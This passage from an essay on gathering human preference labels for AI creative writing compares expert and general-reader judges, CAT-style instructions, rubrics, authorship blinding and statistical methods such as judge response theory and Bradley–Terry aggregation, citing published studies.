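Each quasi-expert also read all 431 stories, while a general reader rated about 14 on average. Someone who has seen 14 stories can hardly tell which phrases or plots are common in the set. Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from how much they read during the study rather than from training. A similar difference in reading may also explain why undergraduates and poets disagreed about haiku.

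The quasi-experts were also better at recognising AI authorship, guessing correctly 94% of the time against 81% for general readers, so they too may have marked down writing because they recognised it as AI-written. There were only two of them, so their shared taste may not be typical of people with similar training.

### Do readers share one standard?

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that studies of AI writing reach conflicting results because readers value different things, so no single ranking of human and AI texts holds for everyone. They combined five existing collections, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers in total. For each story, they measured 17 features, such as sentence length, range of topics and changes of emotion. They then fitted a separate model for each reader to find which features best predicted that reader's preferences.

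The readers fell into two clusters, although the analysis had no information about their expertise. Sentence complexity, varied vocabulary and readability mattered more in the cluster made up mostly of general readers, while topic range, sentence rhythm and emotional tone mattered more in the cluster with most of the experts. Literature students were spread across both. Marco and colleagues also report how often readers preferred the AI texts in four of the collections.

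| Readers | Source of the human texts | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | 58% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 23% |
| 6 literary experts | The Spanish novelist Patricio Pron | 13% |
| 7 critics and writers | *The New Yorker* | 2% |

The human writing gets stronger from row to row as the readers become more expert, so expertise may not explain the pattern. Business students might well have preferred stories from *The New Yorker* too. No collection had both experts and general readers, so differences between the readers can't be separated from differences between the texts. The clusters have the same weakness, because a feature can predict preferences only in a collection whose stories differ on it. Two readers with identical taste could have ended up in different clusters because they read different stories.

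The experiment with MFA-trained readers is better evidence that the two groups have different standards, because both groups judged the same pairs. The reanalysis adds a plausible account of how the standards differ, which broadly matches the reasons that readers gave in their own words. Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard for good writing may be an oversimplification. This means a developer needs to decide whose standard defines "better" before collecting labels.

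### Experts set the standards of a field

Switching between experts and general readers would reverse more than a third of a developer's labels on Chakrabarty and Dhillon's prompted pairs. By majority vote, experts favoured the human excerpt in 124 of the 150 pairs, while general readers did so in only 66. On at least 58 pairs, therefore, most experts chose the human text and most general readers chose the AI text.

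The main argument for using experts comes from the reasoning behind CAT. Editors decide what to publish, juries decide what to honour, and teachers decide what students read, so together they largely determine what counts as good work in a field. On this view, whether a story succeeds as literary fiction depends on what such people would think of it, which a popular vote does not measure.

Any expert panel represents only part of its field. Several of the writers whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed criticised their own training. One noted that MFA students tend to arrive having read the same books, and another compared the homogenising influence of the programmes to that of AI. Some of the experts' agreement may therefore reflect a shared education. This is a good reason not to treat graduates of a few American programmes as representative of all literary judgement, but it is a weaker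 argument against using experts in general, since a developer can also recruit critics, genre editors and writers who trained elsewhere.

There is also a practical argument for experts that doesn't depend on their authority. People who use a language model every day read far more of its writing than study participants do, and a phrase that seems vivid the first time may irritate them by the thirtieth. If so, experts who already notice such habits could predict users' opinions after a few months better than the users' own first impressions could. None of these studies followed readers over time, so this is a hypothesis, but it may be the best reason for a commercial developer to pay for expert judgement.

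### Readers are the audience

Film industry members vote for the Academy Awards, and the public votes for the People's Choice Awards. People treat the public vote as a separate judgement rather than a failed attempt to predict the Oscars. If a film is meant to entertain a wide audience, that audience's opinion is direct evidence of whether it succeeded. By the same reasoning, a parent who asks a model for a bedtime story is a better judge of the result than a novelist.

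Chakrabarty and colleagues think their general readers are closer to the book-buying public than MFA graduates are. They also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. A model trained only on expert preferences might get worse in that audience's judgement.

But a paid comparison of two excerpts is quite different from a popular award. People who vote for a favourite film have usually chosen to watch it and still remember it. The readers on Prolific spent a few minutes on passages in the style of authors whose books they might never buy. Their choices measure a first impression, and a reader can prefer an excerpt without wanting to read the whole book. The readers also didn't know which text came from a model, so the study can't show whether knowing would have changed their preferences.

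Averaging these readers' choices creates a further problem. Because they agreed only slightly (a kappa of .08), their individual tastes mostly cancelled out, leaving what little they had in common. Judging by their explanations, that was probably a liking for clear, smooth prose. A reward model trained on the pooled choices would push every story towards such prose, including stories for people who enjoy difficult ones. The argument for asking the audience is therefore much stronger when the judges regularly read the kind of writing being judged, such as romance or horror, than when they are whoever is available online.

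### Do experts resist new work?

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth gains acceptance less because its opponents change their minds than because they die and a new generation grows up with it. This idea, known as Planck's principle, is awkward for any method that relies on established experts, because people who have mastered the current standards have the most reason to reject work that breaks them. In art, the jury of the Paris Salon rejected Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe* in 1863, which is now among the most famous paintings of its century.

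Defenders of CAT limit their strongest claims to everyday creativity, which partly answers the objection that experts can fail to foresee radical changes in literature. Most requests to a language model are for competent work in a familiar form, and experts can judge such work without that foresight. The evidence on AI writing also gives little reason to think that general readers would be more open to new work. In the study of five-sentence stories, the quasi-experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed from the rest, while the general readers gave them lower ones.

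The MFA-trained readers were also willing to choose AI writing once fine-tuning had removed its usual faults. This suggests that they aren't hostile to all AI writing, but it doesn't show that they are open to new styles, because the fine-tuned models were imitating authors the literary world already admires. We still don't know how experts would respond to a good story in an unfamiliar style.

The objection is stronger in training than in ordinary CAT research. A painter whose work is wrongly rejected by a jury can exhibit it elsewhere, but if a reward model learns the same prejudice, the language model gradually stops producing that kind of work for anyone. Planck's principle suggests that the panel's members should keep changing. Younger writers, and editors of small magazines that publish experimental work, are likely to have different blind spots from established novelists. Replacing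 general readers with experts, or the reverse, won't solve the problem.

### Choosing a pool for a purpose

Whether to collect judgements from experts or general readers depends on who will read the writing and what the developer wants to learn.

| Purpose | Whose judgement to collect |
|---|---|
| Literary fiction or poetry for publication | Editors, critics and writers who work in that form |
| Finding stock phrases and other habits of AI writing | Experts or quasi-experts who have read a lot of it |
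| Genre fiction for sale | Regular readers of the genre, with some of its editors |
| Everyday requests, such as a bedtime story | People who make such requests |
| Predicting a wide public's first impression | Large numbers of general readers |

The evidence is strongest for the last row, because the experiment with 516 general readers measured it. The row on genre fiction is mostly inference, since none of these studies recruited judges for their interest in a genre.

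A developer who trains on one group's preferences can use the other group as a check, because the second group may not share the first one's biases. If a model's win rate keeps rising among general readers while experts like its stories less and less, the model may be learning to sound polished at the expense of everything else. A few hundred expert judgements at intervals during training would be enough to notice a large fall in expert approval, and would cost far less than having experts label the whole dataset.

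## What to ask the judges, and whether to train them

The choice of judges determines whose standard the labels should reflect, but the instructions can change that standard. In CAT, experts rate how creative each work is, using their own judgment. In preference tasks, judges more often choose the better of two texts, and some tasks include a rubric or a training course.

### Creative, well made or enjoyable

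The wording of the question matters because the most original story may not be the best written or the best liked. In CAT studies of art, the correlation between creativity and technical goodness has ranged from .13 to .77, so a judge who takes "better" to mean "more skilful" may or may not give much the same ratings as one asked about creativity.

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence on stories in *Art or Artifice?* They took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story from a one-sentence summary of each plot. Ten experts (teachers of creative writing, literary agents and writers with graduate degrees) read the stories in groups of four that shared a plot, with three experts assigned to each group. Each expert answered 14 yes-or-no questions about every story in the group, then ranked the four by personal preference.

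The *New Yorker* story came first in 89% of the rankings and passed 85% of the tests, so the choice of question made little difference to its lead. GPT-4 and Claude were much closer to each other, passing 28% and 30% of the tests. On the three tests of originality, GPT-4 passed 24% and Claude only 10%, yet the experts were almost twice as likely to rank Claude's story second as GPT-4's. A developer would probably have favoured GPT-4 after asking which story was more original, but would have favoured Claude after asking which one the experts preferred. Twelve stories per model is a small sample, but the same experts answered both questions about the same stories.

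Asking judges "Which is better?" is reasonable if the developer wants stories that succeed as a whole, but it leaves each judge to decide how much originality should count. To test whether this matters, the developer could take a few hundred pairs of stories and ask one group of judges which story in each pair is better, and another group from the same pool which is more original. Separate groups are safer because a judge who has just called a story better may call it more original to be consistent. If the two groups' majorities rarely differ, one question is enough.

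### The wording of CAT instructions

Kaufman and colleagues had the judges read every haiku twice, first to sort the poems into three groups and then to score them from 1 to 6, with decimals allowed. They told the judges to use their "expert sense" of which poems were more creative and said they did not need to explain or defend their ratings.

Kaufman and colleagues gave the story judges five numbered instructions. They told the judges which two titles the students had chosen between, and asked them to rate each story from 1 to 10 by comparing the stories with one another instead of with an outside standard. They also told the judges that the writers were participants in a psychology experiment who did not identify themselves as writers. Finally, they asked the judges to try to use the full scale and to judge creativity alone, ignoring spelling and punctuation, again without giving reasons.

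Most of this wording is about how to use the scale, and none of it explains what creativity is. A judge who reads everything once before giving any numbers already knows the range when rating the first poem. Knowing who wrote the stories helps a professional writer avoid giving everything a 1. The undergraduates were also told to use their expert sense, although they had no expertise, so instructions designed for experts may have contributed to their low agreement.

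### Ratings or choices

Ratings are efficient when many works belong in one comparison. A judge who rates 205 poems implicitly compares 20,910 pairs. But a judge who uses only whole numbers and spreads the poems evenly will tie one pair in six on a six-point scale, and one in three on a three-point scale. Cseh and Jeffries cite research that favours five to seven points. Two responses from the same model will often deserve the same rating on any of these scales, whereas choosing directly between them makes the judge look for a difference.

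A text's rating also depends on the other texts in the set. Baer (2008), in *Divergent Thinking Tests Have Problems, But This Is Not the Solution*, notes that a poem may look highly creative among pedestrian poems and uncreative among original ones. Ratings from different batches therefore can't be pooled safely, which is a problem for a developer who collects data for months while the models improve. A choice between two texts avoids this problem because the judge sees both.

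A third option is to have judges rank a small group of stories, as the experts in *Art or Artifice?* did. Ranking four stories orders all six pairs after four readings, whereas comparing each pair separately would take 12. That is much less reading when the stories average 1,400 words. But the six labels are not independent, because an expert who misreads one story may get three of them wrong.

Asking judges to choose between pieces or rank a few at a time seems the better default for model writing. None of the studies described here had one panel rate stories singly and a matched panel compare them in pairs, so we don't know how much the format raises or lowers accuracy.

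### The case against rubrics

Some dataset builders train their judges at length. WritingPreferenceBench, a test set of writing preferences, gave its judges eight hours of training on a rubric. CAT forbids such training because it could itself be the reason the judges agree.

Baer's 2008 paper defends the rule against Paul Silvia and colleagues, who had recommended clear instructions, an accepted definition of creativity and training in the scoring system. Baer accepts that these raise agreement, but objects that the ratings lose any validity that comes from the judges' expertise. Judges who had to award one point per metaphor would agree almost perfectly, whether or not they were poets. The ratings would be only as good as the rubric, whose author is usually a psychologist with no standing in the field.

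This objection is weaker when experts write the rubric. For the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, the set of 14 questions in *Art or Artifice?*, eight people with backgrounds in creative writing proposed 126 ways to assess a short story. The researchers sorted these into 14 groups and chose one question for each, such as whether the ending feels "natural and earned". GPT-4 helped to phrase some of the questions and drafted longer explanations, which experts checked. The standard is therefore mostly the experts' own, but the researchers divided it up and gave every part equal weight. This means the number of tests passed can't reflect an expert's view that a superb ending makes up for a flat minor character.

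A second set of experts applied the questions and agreed only moderately, with kappas for single questions from .27 to .66 and a mean of .41. The expert readers of literary imitations described earlier also had a kappa of .41 when choosing the better-written excerpt, though they read different texts. The total number of tests passed was more consistent, with a correlation of .69 between experts, but correlation and kappa are different scales. Adding up 14 answers also cancels noise, much as averaging 14 judges does.

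Even the moderate kappas may overstate how well the experts could tell similar stories apart. Suppose each expert had noticed only a story's source and had passed stories at random, at the actual pass rate for each source. The pass rates for whether a story works at several levels of meaning were 89% for *The New Yorker*, 11% for GPT-4, 6% for Claude and 3% for GPT-3.5. Two such experts would agree on 86% of the stories. The agreement expected by chance is 60%, so kappa would be .65. The table compares this calculation with the published kappas.

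| Question | Published kappa | Kappa from source alone |
|---|---|---|
| Parts form a coherent whole | .27 | .28 |
| Balance of scene and summary | .27 | .35 |
| Ending feels earned | .48 | .44 |
| Original theme | .66 | .43 |
| Several levels of meaning | .66 | .65 |
| Mean of all 14 questions | .41 | .40 |

On average, differences between the four sources could account for nearly all of the experts' agreement. Originality of theme is the clearest exception. Experts may have agreed more about stories from the same source than this suggests, because a strict expert and a lenient one can give different answers while ranking the stories in the same order. The estimate is also rough, with only 12 stories per source. Still, a rubric that separates *New Yorker* stories from those by 2023 models may not help much in choosing between two stories by one model, a common task in preference data.

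### Calibrating novices on rated examples

Another kind of training replaces written criteria with examples that experts have already rated. Dollinger and Shafran (2005), in *Note on Consensual Assessment Technique in Creativity Research*, used drawings students had made from a standard starting stimulus. Five artists rated the drawings using the usual CAT procedure. Five psychologists rated them after looking at 16 drawings from an earlier study, along with the ratings experts had given those. The two groups' average ratings correlated .87 for quality of drawing and .90 for overall "creative Gestalt."

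Kaufman and Baer, who report these two correlations, describe the study as a small one, with just 20 drawings. But its abstract mentions 200 students and "20 ratings of product creativity". Ten judges who each rated two qualities would produce 20 ratings per drawing, so the study almost certainly had about 200 drawings. The larger number would make the correlations more precise. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of .90 is .76 to .96 with 20 drawings and .87 to .92 with 200.

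The comparison lacks a group of psychologists who saw no examples, so nobody can say how much of the match came from the 16 drawings. A later experiment on children's paintings had such a control group. According to Pacific Standard's *Can You Learn to Judge Creativity?*, some participants had a short lesson on the components of creativity, rated practice paintings from 1 to 7 and then saw the experts' ratings. Their later ratings were closer to the experts' than those of people who had done an unrelated task. When they rated the same paintings again four weeks later, they were also more consistent with their earlier ratings. Since they had both a lesson and feedback, the result doesn't show which of the two helped.

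Most of Baer's objection doesn't apply to this kind of calibration, because the standard still comes from uncoached experts. Cseh and Jeffries point out that Amabile herself, writing with Hennessey and Mueller, accepted such calibration in some circumstances. Kaufman and Baer would accept trained novices as judges of everyday creativity if someone first shows that their ratings match experts'. They doubt that the training would carry over from poems to stories, and are unsure whether it would carry over even between haiku and sonnets.

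Dollinger and Shafran recommend their method only where the task stays the same and the participants are similar. For a developer, each new model is rather like a new group of participants. Judges trained on examples from last year's model may not know which phrases are stale in this year's, so the examples need replacing whenever the model's style changes noticeably.

### When a rubric helps

A rubric is most useful for qualities that people can describe and check. A student project at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, *Effects of Training Novice Raters in Creativity* (2016), gave novices rubrics of varying detail, with or without practice and feedback. Detailed rubrics and practice made their ratings of quality more accurate, but not their ratings of originality. The published summary gives no figures, so this is weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible because it is easier to explain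 what a finished plot looks like than what an original one looks like.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) points to the same conclusion for language models. One model labelled texts according to an instruction, such as to find jokes that end with a surprise. A second model saw only the labelled texts and tried to reconstruct the instruction. The researchers then checked whether the two instructions gave the same labels on new texts. Across about 1,200 concepts, the second model was good at reconstructing those that depend on a local pattern. Pairs of stronger models may also be able to do this for the coherence of a story's world, but concepts such as "comic voice" appeared to hit a limit, and adding examples helped little.

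People nevertheless agreed moderately or well on 76% of the concepts that models struggled with, which fits CAT's assumption that people can share a standard without being able to write it down. The result is also a direct reason for caution about giving a rubric to a model judge. It applies to human judges only by analogy, because people read a rubric with experience that models may lack.

It makes sense to ask judges explicit questions about requirements, such as whether a story followed the prompt or kept to a stated form, and an open question about overall merit. Developers can also use a rubric to find specific weaknesses to work on, such as a model's endings that keep failing.

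A developer can test whether a rubric does more than make judges agree by comparing their ratings with those of experts who have never seen it. Half the judges, chosen at random, use the rubric and the other half don't, and all of them rate the same new stories as the experts. Ten undergraduates rating stories had an alpha of about .53, and their average should correlate about .54 with that of ten writers. If a rubric raised the students' alpha to .90 only by reducing noise, the correlation with the writers should rise to about .70. If the correlation stayed at .54 despite the higher alpha, its value after correcting for noise would fall from .77 to .59. This would mean that the rubric had moved the students further from the writers' standard while making them look far more reliable.

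Agreement among judges can be misleading. Pacific Standard reports that the untrained judges of children's paintings agreed with one another as much as the experts did, but their ratings did not match the experts'.

### Hiding who wrote the text

Judges should not know whether a person or a model wrote a text, or which model it was. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, measured how much a label alone can change a judgement. They used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions for 30 of those styles from brief instructions. From April to June 2025, 556 people each compared five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the named style.

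One group saw no authorship labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw reversed labels. Thirteen language models did the same task. The table shows how often each kind of judge chose GPT-4's version.

| Labels | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The passages were the same in all three conditions. People's choices shifted by 13.7 percentage points between correct and reversed labels, and the models' choices shifted by 34.3. Correct labels removed people's slight preference for the AI versions.

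The figure for human judges may partly reflect Queneau's fame, because the label for human writing carried his name and the other label carried GPT-4's. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels, using only model judges, and found much the same bias. The judges were also asked about matching a style, so the effect on a general preference could be larger or smaller.

The models had to explain their choices, and their explanations changed with the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction vocabulary under the correct label and called it excessive when it was labeled as AI-written. In a second experiment, with 14 models as both writers and judges, reversing the labels changed the chosen text in 32.5% of cases. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, since models don't always repeat their choices. Even so, a fluent explanation is poor evidence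 that a model judge's choice was sound.

Judges may still recognize AI writing after the labels are removed. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* saw shuffled, anonymous stories and still attributed more than 80% of those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to an AI. They guessed only after judging all four stories in a group, which is the right order because asking earlier invites judges to look for clues. A developer can then check whether the judges' choices follow their guesses. It also helps to delete giveaways such as "Here is the rewritten version", as Haverals and Martin did.

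*Art or Artifice?* also had the models expand their stories until each was within 200 words of its human counterpart, because length can sway judges. Repeated expansion may have padded the stories and made them worse. When both texts come from models, it is probably safer to leave them as they are and check afterwards how often the longer one won.

### Time, order and fatigue

In *Art or Artifice?*, experts took two to two and a half hours to assess each group of four stories, and the researchers paid them $80 per group. Reading the 5,600 words takes less than half an hour at an ordinary speed, so the experts spent most of their time answering 56 questions and writing a reason for each answer. Without the questions and reasons, the same budget would probably have bought several times as many rankings. Reasons are worth paying for on a small sample, where researchers can use them to spot a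 careless judge or a misunderstood question.

The experts could take breaks and revise their answers, but the researchers encouraged them to finish within 24 hours so they would remember all four stories when ranking them. A judge comparing a single pair should have no time limit and be able to reread either text.

The program that shows the pairs should randomise which text appears on the left and the order in which each judge sees the pairs, as Haverals and Martin's did. The developer also has to measure how soon judges tire, for example by repeating a few pairs with the texts swapped, some early in a session and some late. A judge who picks the left-hand text both times is responding to its position. If judges choose the same text again less often late in a session, the sessions are too long.

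Judges who work online may also use a chatbot to do the task. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers had used language models for their tasks. The instructions should forbid this, but researchers can tell whether judges comply only through checks such as measuring reading times.

### A sample instruction

The following wording keeps CAT's open standard and suits experts or quasi-experts comparing two stories. For judges who represent an audience, "Which story did you enjoy more?" is a better main question.

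> Both stories below answer the prompt at the top of the page. Please read each one to the end before you choose. You can reread either one. Which story is the better piece of creative writing? Use your own sense of what makes a good story. We have no list of qualities for you to check, and you don't need to explain your choice. Compare the stories with each other, not with the best fiction you have read. Ignore small slips in spelling and punctuation. Then tell us whether the story you chose is much better or only slightly better. Please don't look the stories up, discuss them with anyone or use an AI tool. If your attention drifts, take a break and come back to this pair later.

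## Combining the judgements into labels

Once several judges have compared the same two stories, the developer has to turn their answers into labels for training a reward model. Every method of doing this assumes something about why judges disagree. Some may have been careless, some may rate everything harshly, and some may like a different kind of story. A method that handles one of these problems well can make another worse.

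### Averages when judges see different works

Many CAT researchers still score a work by the plain average of its ratings. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three trained judges rate 1,103 ideas for workplace and environmental problems, then averaged the three ratings of each idea. Averaging weights every judge equally and treats disagreement as error that will cancel out. If every judge rates every work, a severe judge who takes a point off each one doesn't change the ranking.

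Differences in severity between judges become a problem when the judges see different works, as they do in most large datasets. In the earlier example of four poems, judges 1 and 2 both ranked them A, B, C, D, but judge 2 gave each poem one point less. Suppose judge 1 had read only B and D, giving them 5 and 2, and judge 2 had read only A and C, also giving them 5 and 2. A and B would tie, and so would C and D, although both judges think A is better than B and C is better than D. If judge 2 had been two points more severe instead of one, the worse poem in each pair would have scored higher.

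How much differences in severity matter depends on the judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two trained people marking the same set of student essays differed in average severity by no more than 1% of the scale. On the same essays, the most lenient and most severe model judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale. The model judges' correlations with human scores were all between .47 and .56, so a developer who chose judges by correlation would not have noticed this difference.

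One remedy is to standardise within each judge. If judge $j$ gives work $i$ a rating of $x_{ij}$, and that judge's ratings have a mean of $m_j$ and a standard deviation of $s_j$, the standardised rating is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - m_j}{s_j}$$

Standardising removes differences in how severe judges are and how widely they spread their ratings, but it assumes that every judge received an equally good batch. In the example, Judge 2 happened to get the better poems, which completely hid the difference in severity. Both judges gave one 5 and one 2, so standardising leaves the ties unchanged.

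Large random batches make such accidents unlikely. If two judges each read 20 randomly chosen stories, the average quality of their batches will typically differ by about a third of a standard deviation. With 200 stories each, the difference shrinks to about a tenth. Batches from different months are not random, though. If the models have improved since January, a judge who joins in June reads better stories, and standardising erases the improvement.

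Pairwise choices remove the effect of judges' severity without assuming anything about batches, but they can't compare texts that no judge saw together. In the example, judge 1 would have preferred B to D and judge 2 would have preferred A to C, which doesn't show how A compares with B. A reward model can fill some of these gaps because it scores texts by their content and can apply what it learned from one pair to another.

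### Judge response theory

In *Judge response theory?*, Myszkowski and Storme (2019) called on creativity researchers to model the judges as well as the works. The idea comes from educational testing, where item response theory estimates each question's difficulty together with each student's ability. Judge response theory replaces students with works and questions with judges. A severe judge is like a hard question, because only a very good work gets a high mark from that judge.

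The model gives each work $i$ an unknown quality $\theta_i$, on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each judge $j$ has a threshold $\beta_{jk}$ for every step of the rating scale, which is the quality at which that judge is as likely as not to give a rating higher than $k$. Severe judges have high thresholds. Each judge also has a discrimination, $\alpha_j$, which measures how sharply their ratings respond to quality. One common version, the graded response model, combines the three:

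$$P(\text{judge } j \text{ rates work } i \text{ above } k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_j(\theta_i - \beta_{jk})}}$$

A judge with a discrimination of 1.8 will give more than a 4 to 86% of stories one standard deviation above the judge's threshold for doing so, and to 14% of stories one standard deviation below it. For a judge with a discrimination of 0.7, the figures are 67% and 33%. The second judge's ratings contain much less information about quality, so the model gives them less weight.

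Differences of this size are realistic. In *Planning Missing Data Designs for Human Ratings in Creativity Research*, Forthmann, Goecke and Beaty fitted a closely related model to three psychology undergraduates' ratings of 3,236 ideas for using a box or a rope. The students' discriminations were 0.72, 0.77 and 1.83, and the most discriminating student was also by far the most severe. *AGC-Bench* (2026) fitted the graded response model to three AI judges of creative work, and the most lenient and most severe differed by nearly one standard deviation of quality.

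Nobody knows the quality of the works in advance, so a computer has to estimate it together with the judges' thresholds and discriminations. In outline, it starts with rough guesses of quality and finds the threshold and discrimination values that best explain each judge's ratings. It then uses those values to improve the estimates of quality, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

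This only works if the judges' batches overlap. Judges 1 and 2 had no poem in common, so no statistical method could have separated judge 2's severity from the quality of the poems. If both had also rated a fifth poem, a one-point gap on it would have been weak evidence that they differed in severity, and a gap on twenty shared poems would have been good evidence. Each judge also has to rate enough works to allow estimates of several numbers, which for a five-point scale are four thresholds and a discrimination.

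Forthmann and colleagues simulated ways of dividing the rating work among judges. They rotated through every combination of judges, which gives everyone a similar workload and links all the batches. With four judges and 1,000 ideas, scores correlated .83 on average with the true quality when every judge rated every idea. Collecting three ratings per idea, plus a fourth rating for 20% of the ideas, still reached the researchers' target of .80 and cost 22% less. But a correlation of .80 corresponds to a reliability of only .64, below the .75 suggested earlier for preference data. The researchers also advise rerunning the simulation for other judges and tasks, which applies here because stories differ a great deal from uses for a rope.

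The many-facet Rasch model is a simpler relative that gives every judge the same discrimination and describes each judge's severity with a single number. *GIM* (2026), a test of language models on varied reasoning tasks, found this reasonable for its five model judges, whose scores differed mostly by a constant amount. But the judges agreed less on subjective criteria than on quantitative ones. An exploratory analysis in *LLM Judges as Raters* also found that a model judge's severity varied with the quality of the essay. For creative writing, it is safer to check whether a single severity fits each judge before relying on it.

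### When adjusting for judges changes the scores

Two reanalyses of creativity ratings led to different conclusions about whether such models are worth the effort. Primi, Silvia and colleagues (2019), in *Applying many-facet Rasch modeling in the assessment of creativity*, used four judges' ratings of ideas from 298 people. When all four judges rated everything, the adjusted scores and plain averages correlated at .99. They then removed half the ratings, so that different pairs of judges scored different people. The plain averages correlated at only .79 with the full-data scores, while the adjusted scores correlated at .95. When they kept only a quarter of the ratings, the correlations fell to .64 and .74 respectively. In a smaller set of metaphors, the adjustment made little or no difference.

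In *Controlling Rater Effects in Divergent Thinking Assessment*, Pellegrino, Saretzki and Benedek (2025) found almost no benefit from adjusting scores for differences between judges. Three judges rated unusual uses that 201 people had suggested for everyday objects. After the researchers removed a third of the ratings, the adjusted and plain scores both correlated .97 with the full-data scores. The judges differed considerably in severity, but Pellegrino and colleagues point out that the judges agreed well about which ideas were more creative.

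How the researchers removed ratings probably matters too. Pellegrino and colleagues chose two judges at random for each idea, and the average person had about 24 ideas, so severe and lenient judges would largely have balanced out in each person's score. In Primi and colleagues' study, the same two judges scored all of a person's ideas, so their severity stayed in the average. A single story written by a model is more like the second case, because it gets a handful of ratings and there are no ratings of other ideas to balance them.

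Adjusting for judges' severity is worthwhile when different judges rate different stories one at a time. It adds little when the same panel rates everything. Severity also has little effect when judges choose between two texts, but carelessness and taste affect choices as much as ratings.

### Majority votes and the Bradley–Terry loss

The simplest way to combine several choices is a majority vote, which records the text that most judges preferred. It treats one text as better and the minority judges as mistaken. Suppose 60% of a pool prefers text A. Five randomly chosen judges will give A a majority 68% of the time, and 25 judges will do so 85% of the time. Adding judges makes the label more likely to match the pool's majority, but the label still doesn't record that 40% of the pool preferred B.

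Whether this matters depends on how the reward model uses the label. Training reduces a penalty called the loss, which for the Bradley–Terry model is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}\right)$$

The loss is 0.69 if the two texts have equal scores, 0.31 if the chosen text scores one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

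Suppose three of five judges chose A. If the developer enters all five choices, the total loss for the pair is lowest when A leads by $\ln(3/2)$, or 0.41 points. The reward model then predicts that 60% of judges will choose A, which matches the vote. If the developer enters only the majority label, the loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, so this pair always pushes the scores further apart. In practice, other pairs limit how far apart the scores move, but the majority label still omits how close the vote was. Entering all five choices keeps that information and requires no new judgements.

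The Bradley–Terry model treats judges as interchangeable, so it can't distinguish strong disagreement from indifference. Judges may split evenly between two stories because half of them love an experimental story that the other half can't stand, or because nobody can tell the two stories apart. In both cases, each story gets 50% of the votes and the model gives the two stories equal scores.

### Weighting judges by their agreement with the rest

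A developer who suspects that some judges are clicking at random can give less weight to those who often disagree with the others. This is sensible if all the judges share one standard and differ only in how carefully they apply it, but it also gives less weight to a careful minority with a different standard.

Weighting each judge by their correlation with the rest of the panel can give the most consistent judges the least weight. In a hypothetical panel of ten poets and 100 students, with the reliabilities and the correlation from the poem study by Kaufman and colleagues, a typical poet would correlate about .21 with the average of the other 109 judges once each judge's ratings were standardised, and a typical student about .33. The poets' share of the total weight would fall from 9% under equal weighting to 6%, even though they agree with one another much better than the students do.

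Judge response theory has the same weakness. It measures each judge's discrimination using a quality scale estimated from everyone's ratings, so a large majority mostly determines the scale. The poets would appear to discriminate poorly because they respond to different things than the students do. The usual models assume that all the judges are rating one underlying quality, which may not be true of a mixed panel.

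Experts may also look unreliable because they disagree with one another. Dumas and colleagues describe a study in which experienced design engineers agreed less about students' designs than non-experts did. They suggest that the engineers may have accumulated different knowledge over their careers, or may not have been motivated to rate student work. Agreement weighting would give the engineers less weight in either case, but only a lack of motivation would be a good reason to do so.

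A better test of carelessness is whether judges make the same choice when they see the same pair again a week later. Those who click at random will often reverse their choice, while those with unusual but settled taste will usually repeat it. If the developer does weight judges by their agreement with others, they should compare each judge's choices only with those of other judges from the same pool.

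### Experts as a minority in a mixed panel

Even when every judge counts equally, ten poets have little influence on a panel with 100 students. The table shows the results of averaging all 110 judges and of giving each group's average half the weight. Kaufman and colleagues did not publish these results. The figures were calculated from the correlation between the groups' averages (.216) and the spread of those averages (.90 for the poets and .87 for the students). The percentages use the same conversion to pairs as before.

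| Combined score | Correlation with students | Correlation with poets | Pairs in the students' order | Pairs in the poets' order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 110 judges weighted equally | .99 | .31 | 97% | 60% |
| The two groups weighted equally | .77 | .79 | 78% | 79% |

The students alone would have put 57% of pairs in the poets' order. Adding ten poets raises this by only three percentage points, so the developer would have paid for expert judgement that had little effect on the labels. If the students used a longer rating scale than the poets, as seems likely, converting their ratings to the poets' scale before averaging would raise the .31 only to about .38.

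Weighting the groups equally produces a compromise, but the resulting order differs from each group's own on more than a fifth of pairs. It also gives each poet ten times the influence of each student, which is a decision about whose taste counts. Any choice of weights involves such a decision. If the developer simply averages all 110 judges, the weights depend on how many people they happened to recruit from each group.

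The effect on preference labels can be more drastic because the groups may want opposite things. In the study of literary imitations by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts chose the prompted models' excerpts for quality 27% of the time and general readers 57%. Imagine a pair that exactly matches these averages, with the AI excerpt as text A. If one judge in five is an expert, the expected share for A is

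$$0.2 \times 0.27 + 0.8 \times 0.57 = 0.51$$

The next table shows what a reward model would learn from each kind of panel. These figures are also calculated, not taken from published results. The score gap is how far A's score must exceed B's for the Bradley–Terry model to reproduce the panel's share of votes for A.

| Panel | Share choosing A | Score gap, A minus B | Chance that a majority of five picks A |
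|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 27% | −0.99 | 13% |
| General readers only | 57% | +0.28 | 63% |
| One expert to four general readers | 51% | +0.04 | 52% |

Five experts would label B as better 87% of the time. The mixed panel's label is little better than a coin toss, although the experts had a clear preference and the general readers a mild one. Adding more judges in the same proportions would only make the estimate of the 51% share more precise.

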